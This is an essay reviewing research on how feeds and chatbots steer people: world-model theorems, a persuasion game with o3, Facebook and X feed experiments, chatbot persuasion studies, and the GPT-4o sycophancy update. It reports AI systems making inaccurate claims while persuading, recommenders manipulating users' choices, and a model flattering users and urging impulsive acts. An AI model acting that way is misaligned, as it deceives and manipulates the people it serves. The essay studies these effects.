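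A feed has to keep a model of its readers because of the variety of decisions it may face later. Suppose that on Monday it has data showing whether a reader opened a story about student politics for the politics or for the photographs of her friends. If it will only ever offer her more student stories, and both kinds of reader click on those equally often, it can discard that information. But if on Tuesday it might have to choose between a story about federal politics and an album of photographs from a party, it has to keep the information.

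### What an agent with many goals must learn

Richens and colleagues prove a more demanding result for agents that can follow many different instructions. Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in one sequence. The agent's failure rate, $\delta$, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must achieve a goal at least 54% of the time if the best policy would achieve it 60% of the time.

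Their Theorem 1 states that anyone who can see how such an agent would act on different goals can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.37 when $n = 5$, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, which is nearly useless. At $n = 50$ the maximum error is about 0.11, and reducing it to 0.05 would take sequences of more than 220 sub-goals. So an agent that is good at long tasks must have learned a fairly accurate *predictive model*, whatever its design or training.

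A researcher can recover the model by making the agent choose between bets. Suppose a reader opens each notification with probability 30%. The researcher asks the agent to send the reader ten notifications and to commit at the start to one of two goals, that she opens at most $r$ of them or that she opens more than $r$. If $r$ is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. If $r$ is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. An optimal agent will therefore switch bets between $r = 2$ and $r = 3$, and the researcher can infer that the reader's chance of opening a notification is between about 26% and 35%. With 100 notifications, the range would narrow to between 29.6% and 30.6%. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are almost equally likely to succeed, which is why the error depends on $\delta$.

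This guarantee is weak for rare reactions. If a reaction has a probability of 1%, the error bound at $n = 50$ is about 2 percentage points, so the recovered model could give the reaction a probability of zero. If one message in a hundred drives somebody to despair, an agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned this.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length $n$. The theorem shows only that a model of the environment can be recovered from an agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

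### Why a feed may need less

The result is the opposite for myopic agents. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, nobody can recover any useful limits on the probabilities from its policy. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, and it can do that without knowing how likely success is. The news site in the headline test, for example, would choose the same headline even if all three click rates were ten times higher.

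This supports the first view for short-term steering, but it does not show that real myopic systems lack a model of the people they steer. X's ranking network learns from immediate responses, yet it explicitly predicts many different actions because X's engineers designed it to.

A long-horizon engagement maximiser falls between the cases covered by the two theorems, because it looks beyond the next step but has only one goal. In the earlier example, each extreme item shown had a 25% chance of converting the user. Over 20 rounds, showing only extreme items gets more clicks than showing only moderate ones as long as that chance is above about 8%. An observer who saw the system choose extreme items could therefore infer that conversion was reasonably likely, but not whether the chance was 10% or 90%. The system doesn't need the exact figure either. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned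 its strategy without forecasting what the user would do next.

A population of readers also violates the assumptions of Theorem 1. The theorem requires an environment whose rules never change, but people learn and get bored. Every state must be reachable from every other, but a reader who deletes her account may never come back. The agent must also observe the whole state, but a feed does not observe what its readers think.

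*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last of these requirements and also allows the agent to act at random. The theorem still holds, with a larger error, for goals that concern the true state of the world. But an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes. This exception fits an engagement maximiser well, since its goal consists of clicks and visits that it records.

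A system whose goal is to make readers better informed would be different, because it can't directly observe what they know. To be good at many goals of that kind, it would have to learn how its actions change readers' knowledge. But Cifuentes warns that even this extended result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives some support to the view that steering requires a model of the people steered. Nayebi proves that an agent with only a partial view of its environment must keep a predictive memory if it performs well on average across a range of tasks. He calls this memory "belief-like", but the beliefs are the agent's own expectations about its environment, which need not include anything about what people in it believe. The result also depends on a range of tasks, so it applies more naturally to a chatbot that answers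 all kinds of requests than to a feed that only maximises clicks.

An accurate predictive model may not be a causal one. Suppose a reader's distrust of the council and her anger at it always rise and fall together. A system could forecast both perfectly without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues use a similar two-variable case to show that an agent can be optimal at every goal in a familiar environment without knowing the direction of cause. The direction matters when something new acts on one of the two variables. If an apology from the council removed the reader's distrust, the system would need to know whether her anger depended on that distrust to predict whether the anger would change too.

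*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt: an agent that performs well across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. This is close to Lucas's objection to economists' equations. But the causal model might contain only posts, prices and clicks, and none of these theorems shows that it must include people's beliefs and desires.

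### Persuading a bot and persuading people

Experiments can more easily test whether a system that talks to people uses a *causal model of minds*. Psychologists call the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states *theory of mind*. Most tests of it ask someone to predict what a character in a story will do, and a language model might pass by learning which answers usually go with which stories. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, instead tested whether a persuader could find out what another player knew and wanted, then use this to change that player's choice. They compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

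In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The target doesn't know four of these facts and at first prefers proposal C. If the target learned all of them, it would switch to B. The persuader wants A, and can get it by revealing two of the missing facts and holding back the other two. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most about 7.5% of games.

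In the "revealed" version, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the "hidden" version, the persuader had to find out by talking. The team ran three experiments, each with a different kind of target:

| Target | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Revealed: o3 | Revealed: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| 2. People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
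| 3. People with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

The bot in the first experiment always chose the proposal that best matched its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the hidden version, human persuaders asked it an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. The model asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, so it disclosed more with less information to guide it, and its success rate was no better than chance.

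Moore and colleagues think people had a causal model of the target, while o3 relied on learned associations. They also suggest that o3 might instead be bad at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it has learned. It might do badly with a partner that never volunteers anything, because it learned from conversations between cooperative people. The language model that sorted messages into questions and disclosures could also have made mistakes. Most attempts by human persuaders failed too, and people did no better when they could see the target's values and knowledge.

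In the second experiment, human targets received a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted the values researchers had assigned them. In the hidden version, o3 now won about half its games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed version but not in the hidden one ($p = 0.10$).

The researchers then calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same disclosures. In the hidden version, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the persuasion therefore came from something other than revealing the right two facts. Part of the explanation is harmless, since the bot kept its original choice when two proposals looked equally good, while people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. Judged by their assigned values, human targets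 almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better.

The third experiment used targets' own values, which the team estimated from a survey. Persuaders could now succeed by changing what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems. The model's lead over human persuaders was again significant only in the revealed version, where it won 17 of 18 games.

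These figures exclude 229 of the 413 games in the second experiment and 276 of the 422 in the third. A minority of the excluded games were unfinished. In the rest, the target's choice before any conversation did not fit the values that the researchers had assigned or estimated. The remaining targets may be easier or harder to persuade than other people, and in the third experiment the survey may have inaccurately measured what some targets wanted. When the team relaxed these exclusions, o3's lead in the revealed version remained significant, but the difference between its results in the two versions was no longer significant.

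The experiments show that o3 could persuade people without doing well on a strict test of planning with a theory of mind, but it may still have used information about their minds. Human targets often say what they want without being asked, and the model's 65% against the bot shows that it could use such information once it had it. Choosing facts to suit a target's knowledge and values looks like at least a limited use of a model of minds, although Moore and colleagues think simple matching could explain it. But if volunteered information were the whole explanation, the same disclosures would have persuaded the bot.

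Newer models may also be better at finding out what people think. In a different test, a model has to give other characters particular beliefs by moving objects or directing people into rooms. GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of these tasks and outperformed human participants, though it was less consistent across settings. The test did not involve persuading a real person, so it does not show how GPT-5 would do in Moore's game.

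### Steering through a model of behaviour

A system can also steer people using a detailed model of their behaviour that doesn't represent their beliefs. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple laboratory tasks. They then used this network to train a second system to push those choices towards a target, and showed that the second system could steer real people too. McKee's planner did something similar with a simpler model. Practising on simulated people saves time and can help a system find strategies that succeed only after a long sequence of actions, which someone testing one message at a time would probably miss.

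### How much each kind of understanding matters

If understanding means prediction, a system needs more understanding as its tasks become longer and more varied. A company that compares three headlines needs to learn only which one performs best. A general-purpose assistant that can carry out many long plans must have learned much about how its environment responds, including the people in it if its tasks depend on them. A feed is somewhere in between, and the theorems do not establish how much understanding it needs.

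Steering people does not seem to require a causal model of their minds, at least in short conversations and simple games. But information about what they know and want can make a large difference. With such information, o3's success rate against the bot rose from 6% to 65%. This fits Russell's expectation that systems able to represent minds will steer people more effectively. Future systems could therefore benefit from such a model even if current feeds work without one.

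None of these theorems involves knowing what is good for people. Conant and Ashby's regulator would succeed completely if it made everyone equally miserable, because the outcome would never vary. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can help an agent pursue any well-defined objective, so the model does not determine which objective the agent should choose. In Moore's second experiment, some targets ended up better off because the proposal the persuader wanted happened to suit them too, but the persuader's task was the same whether or not it did.

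## How far feeds and chatbots have moved opinions and behaviour

The people in Moore's experiments were choosing between proposals in a game. Other researchers have measured how feeds and chatbots affect people's votes, moods, political opinions and donations. The reported effects range from a quarter of a percentage point, for a message on election day, to about 20 points, for a chatbot conversation, measured as soon as it ended.

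### A message on election day

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook urged millions of American users to vote and showed them friends who had already voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) used public voting records to compare these users with users who did not get the message. The message raised turnout by 0.39 of a percentage point. A version that left out the friends had no effect, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How A Facebook Experiment Increased Real World Election Turnout*.

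Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the test at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million users whom they could match to voting records. Facebook planned to show most of them a banner about the election and posts about friends who had responded to it, and to show 1% neither. Turnout was 74.08% in the first group and 73.91% in the second. That gap could be due to chance, but after adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the team estimated an effect of 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. The estimate is imprecise because the comparison group had only 150,000 people.

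The banner also influenced people through their friends. Each close friend in the banner group raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.1 percentage points, and users had about five close friends on average. Jones and colleagues estimate that the experiment produced 90,000 votes directly and another 180,000 through friends.

### What 0.24 of a point means for 100 million people

If the same message reached 100 million people and had the same average effect, the number of extra voters would be

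$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0024 = 240{,}000$$

The confidence interval for the figure runs from 30,000 to 440,000. If five close friends each had an effect of 0.1 of a point, they would add about 500,000.

This calculation assumes that the 100 million people resemble the Facebook users whom the team could match to voting records, that the message works as well in another election, and that nobody sends a competing message. The first assumption greatly affects the result. Applying 0.24% to all 254 million eligible Facebook accounts in 2012 would give about 610,000 direct votes. Jones and colleagues got 90,000 because they assumed that the message had no effect on anyone they could not match.

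The calculation also doesn't show which candidate the extra voters choose. To favour one candidate, a platform would have to show the message only to her supporters. If it reached 50 million of them, she would gain 120,000 votes directly. With turnout at 74%, those votes would change the result only if she would otherwise have lost by less than about 0.16 percentage points.

### Moods and hostility

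Facebook also altered the emotional content of users' feeds in an experiment that its researchers published in 2014. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, say the hypothesis was that people adopt positive or negative emotions that are over-represented among their friends' posts. They also warn that such experiments have unknown consequences for participants. A later summary in *Digital emotional regulation paradox* reports measurable changes in what users then posted. But posts are a weak measure of mood, because someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep her good news to herself without feeling any worse.

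For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 American users of X directly how they felt. The participants, recruited in the summer before the 2024 presidential election, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving these posts down or adding more of them. Comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

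People who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change equals about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States, but both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the final survey took place the day after the study ended. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced the anger people reported within the feed by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

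One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group and the other saw 23% more, yet the two groups' feelings changed by similar amounts. Adding a hostile post may therefore have more effect than removing one, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

### Turning the ranking off and on

Piccardi's team designed its own ranking, but a simpler experiment is to replace a platform's ranking with a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this with consenting users of Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably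 change. Related experiments that showed people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed Guess.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and of switching it off. They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so some of them switched to the ranked feed. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

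| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects of switching on are statistically significant. The switching-off comparison included more than three times as many people, so a lack of data does not explain the difference. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

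Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm continues to influence people after they switch it off. It showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. A chronological feed contains posts from every account a person follows, so the activists' posts would keep arriving after people switched back to it. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. If Facebook works in a similar way, Guess and colleagues may have removed the algorithm after it had already had most of its effect.

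The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways that the team did not measure, such as how much control they like to have. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true figure for the Trump question could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

The experiment also doesn't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, but they cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so some of the political tilt may be a by-product of ranking for engagement.

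### Chatbots that set out to persuade

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which a feed cannot. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue for an average of nine minutes. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations shifted opinion more than a 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

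The team studied what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power to build a model added about 1.6 points. *Post-training*, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large amount of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The team also built a system that works much like the headline test. A chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for open models. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

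Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by only 0.43 points on average. Models received people's starting opinions and their reasons for them and, in some versions, details such as age and politics, but no method of personalisation added as much as one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade.

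Information about the target helped o3 much more in Moore's game, but the persuader in that game had to reveal exactly the right facts. A chatbot in an ordinary political conversation can make dozens of claims, one of which may happen to suit the listener, and can learn what she thinks from her replies. Making many claims may therefore partly replace knowing the person, which supports the view that steering needs little understanding.

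### More persuasive, less accurate

Across the 2025 experiments, an automated checker rated 81% of the chatbots' checkable claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows the effects on persuasion and accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
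|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make facts up | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than six claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

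The falsehoods look more like a side effect of producing so many claims than the reason people were persuaded, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The system that picked replies was not rewarded for accuracy.

### Chatbots against professionals

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 listeners. Conversations about policy had a median length of 14 minutes, and listeners were not told whether they were typing to a person. Chatbots shifted opinion by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary volunteers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions.

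Debaters who then practised against the AI, and saw what it would have said, still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the team made the AI keep to about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters did, it only tied with them. Its usual replies were almost 300 words long and arrived in under a second. With these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

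Listeners were bad at noticing which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with a listener's feeling that the other side had lied, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. This is some evidence against Mercier's argument that people are vigilant about what they hear, at least when claims arrive this fast.

In the fourth experiment, people could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. The format suited Claude, because canvassers had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. People may also be much more willing to give away a few pence of an unexpected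 bonus than to sign up for a monthly payment.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

An operator who wants votes or donations may measure opinions instead because they are easier to record. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested how good that proxy is. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

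The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose most among those who already did, so a chatbot can change people's behaviour without changing their opinions.

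Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing across the 15 versions in the first experiment ($r = 0.05$). But with so few versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The contrast between strategies is better evidence that a system tuned to change opinions might not be the best at changing behaviour.

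### Why null results do not settle the matter

In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, replacing the ranking algorithm for three months during an election did not have a large average effect on users' attitudes. The experiments are often cited as evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on people's politics, but they leave several other possibilities open.

Three months is short compared with the years many users had already spent on ranked feeds. The X experiment suggests that removing an algorithm may not undo its influence, particularly if people keep following the accounts they found through it.

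Researchers also changed one platform at a time, for a small share of its users. A user whose Facebook feed becomes chronological may still see ranked videos elsewhere, and their friends and the newspapers they read still write posts for ranked feeds. These experiments cannot measure how ranking has changed what everybody posts. Experiments in which people leave a platform remove more of its influence. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, in 2020, leaving Facebook lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

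The experiments that detected no effect on attitudes did find a large effect on behaviour, with people spending much less time on the platforms. The petition experiments are another reason not to infer behaviour from opinions.

The algorithms were built to maximise engagement, not to persuade, and may not change people's views simply because doing so would bring no more clicks. X's own algorithm did not measurably affect hostility between the parties, but Piccardi's team affected it within a week by targeting hostile posts. An owner who optimised a feed to change political opinions might get much larger effects than experiments on existing feeds have found.

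The experiments could also have missed small effects, though this is not evidence that such effects exist. When Gauthier's team switched the algorithm off, the margin of error on the question about Ukraine's president was about three percentage points either way. A real change of two points, or two million people in a population of 100 million, could easily have gone undetected.

### How much of the effect lasts

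Sceptics reply that the chatbot experiments, by contrast, overstate how much chatbots would persuade people outside a survey. Researchers paid people to spend several minutes reading political arguments, with no rival message and nothing else to do, and usually measured the effect immediately. All three Hackenburg papers acknowledge that this kind of attention would be hard to get elsewhere.

The follow-ups support the sceptics. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted listeners from the contest with professionals. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months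 later, and those who had talked to Claude did not give statistically significantly more of it.

After five months, 14% of the AI's effect on opinions remained. If the effect had kept fading as fast as it did in the first month of the 2025 study, only about 1% would have remained, although the two studies used different models and issues. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a change lasting this long is hard to explain as participants saying what researchers wanted to hear.

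But the remaining effect applies only to people who had the conversation. If one adult in twenty would talk politics with a persuasive chatbot without being paid, a lasting shift of 1.9 points among them would move the population's average opinion by less than 0.1 of a point on a 100-point scale. Unlike the turnout figure, this average shift cannot be converted into a number of people, because everyone could have moved slightly or a few could have moved a long way.

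The sceptics' objection about attention applies less to feeds, since people already choose to spend time on them. It may also come to apply less to chatbots as people consult them more often. The effect of one conversation fades, but nobody has yet tested whether regular conversations over several months would sustain or increase it.

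## What optimising for engagement and approval has done to users

A service can serve its users badly even if it barely changes their opinions. People who hold the third view predict that when companies optimise for clicks, minutes, comments or approval, these numbers will rise while something the numbers don't measure gets worse. Several large services have run long enough to test that prediction, and some of the best evidence comes from the companies' own documents.

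### From clicks to watch time

YouTube once recommended videos largely by how many people clicked on them, which gave uploaders a reason to write misleading titles. In 2012 it began to favour videos that kept people watching. Three of its engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explained in a 2016 paper that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. YouTube later said the 2012 change immediately cut views by 20%, a loss it accepted for the sake of a better measure.

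The new proxy was better, but it had a bias of its own. In this invented example, a man is looking for help with a dripping tap:

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title with nothing useful behind it | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Clear three-minute repair guide | 6% | 3 | 0.18 |
| Long feud between two plumbers | 4% | 20 | 0.80 |

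Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first. Ranking by watch time moves it to last place, but also puts the video about the feud well ahead of the guide that would help him fix his tap, because a three-minute guide can add at most three minutes of watch time per view.

The misleading titles were an adversarial Goodhart failure, because uploaders with their own aims exploited the measure. Watch time is more prone to extremal Goodhart failure. Watching for three minutes rather than 30 seconds is a fair sign that a video was useful, but watching for a third hour at two in the morning may only mean that the viewer can't stop. YouTube has since added surveys that ask viewers to rate what they watched, so it evidently came to see watch time as an incomplete measure too.

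### Points for conversation

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations among friends and family, over passive viewing. To do this, it had to score how meaningful each interaction was. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021 that included an early set of weights. According to the Wall Street Journal, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Before those adjustments, four substantial comments outscored 100 likes, whether the comments were friendly or hostile.

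According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found after the ranking change that misinformation, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking rewarded attacks on opponents. One party's staff in Poland estimated that it had raised the negative share of their posts from half to 80%.

Provoking people raises the number of comments without making the conversation more meaningful, which is a causal failure. The failure became adversarial as well when the parties changed what they wrote to suit the measure.

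A change to a single weight gives better evidence that the ranking was responsible. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020, people saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

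Facebook replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed. This is consistent with the documents, which show what the ranking rewarded but not how much it changed society. They are also a selection made by a critic of the company and summarised by newspapers.

### The case for trusting clicks

Companies that rank by engagement can make a serious argument that they give people what they want. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose (*revealed preference*) and put less trust in what people say they want (*stated preference*). Someone who tells a survey that she wants more foreign news but spends the evening reading about celebrity divorces may have described the person she would like to be. If so, a feed that shows her celebrity news is serving her, and its critics merely disapprove of her taste.

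Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) set out this defence in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* before testing it. They note that in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the service with its ranked feed than with a chronological one. By the standard of revealed preference, people preferred the ranked feed.

Defenders also say that a feed may simply pass on what authors supply and audiences demand. Studies of YouTube found that viewers of extreme political channels often arrived through subscriptions or links on other sites, although many people had suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. This finding suggests that many of the viewers were already looking for such material. Similarly, hostile posts might get more engagement than others only because people choose to follow hostile authors.

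### What Twitter users wanted to see

Milli's team designed an audit that could separate these explanations. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the team collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated all of the roughly 20 tweets in random order, without being told which list they came from.

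The chronological list controls for whom people follow. If people saw hostile tweets only because they followed hostile authors, both lists should have contained similar amounts of hostility. The ratings also show whether people wanted the tweets that the algorithm picked.

The team reported differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones.

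| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean a random ranked tweet was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.18 corresponds to about 55%, so users did dislike the ranked political tweets, but only mildly.

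Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). But they also felt a little happier (+0.12), so the ranking seems to have selected for strong feeling in general, not just anger.

The defence therefore holds up for tweets as a whole, since people liked the ranked tweets about as much as the chronological ones or slightly more. It holds up poorly for political tweets, because people were less likely to say they wanted the ones the ranking picked. Users' choice of whom to follow can't explain the extra hostility either, because the chronological list already reflects that choice.

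This could be an extremal failure, if replies are a good sign of value up to the point where people reply out of fury. Or engagement may never have been a good proxy for the value of a political tweet. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because it covered only the top of the ranking.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and a feed that optimised for it might leave them more comfortable but no better informed about their opponents. However, there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, so the list could not include many civil tweets from the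 other side if few were available.

The audit captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. They rated 20 tweets in a row, which is not much like scrolling past them. The audit may also understate the effect of ranking. The later experiment on X found that people follow some accounts because the algorithm once showed them those accounts, and authors may learn to write what the algorithm ranks highly. Both would make the chronological list more like the ranked one.

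### Better service or better bait

Clicks can rise because a recommender has learned what people like. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) points out that they can also rise because it has learned to exploit the limits of people's judgement so that they consume too much. Shops can do this by placing a slightly worse camera beside another at the same price, which makes customers more likely to buy the better one. A recommender that chooses a whole list of items could find such pairings by trial and error, without any model of why they work.

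The study proposes a way to distinguish between learning users' preferences and manipulating them. The method estimates users' initial preferences, collects training data, trains a recommendation algorithm and lets it interact with users, then calculates how far the algorithm manipulated their choices and how far their preferences shifted. Across synthetic and real-world datasets, a high click rate did not necessarily mean that an algorithm had better learned users' initial preferences, because algorithms could also get clicks by prompting people to choose items they had not favoured at the start. The training data affected how manipulative an algorithm became, and more powerful algorithms were more sensitive to that data.

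This supports the view that clicks can rise through a causal failure, in which the system gets users to click without giving them what they want. But neither score measures whether a user would endorse the change in her choices, and a benchmark run on datasets can't show how common manipulation is on live services.

### An update that flattered its users

Chatbot companies can ask users directly whether they approve of a reply. ChatGPT's users, for example, can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. This seems closer to a stated preference than a click does, because the user has to stop and make a judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI found that using these ratings could cause problems.

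On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day.

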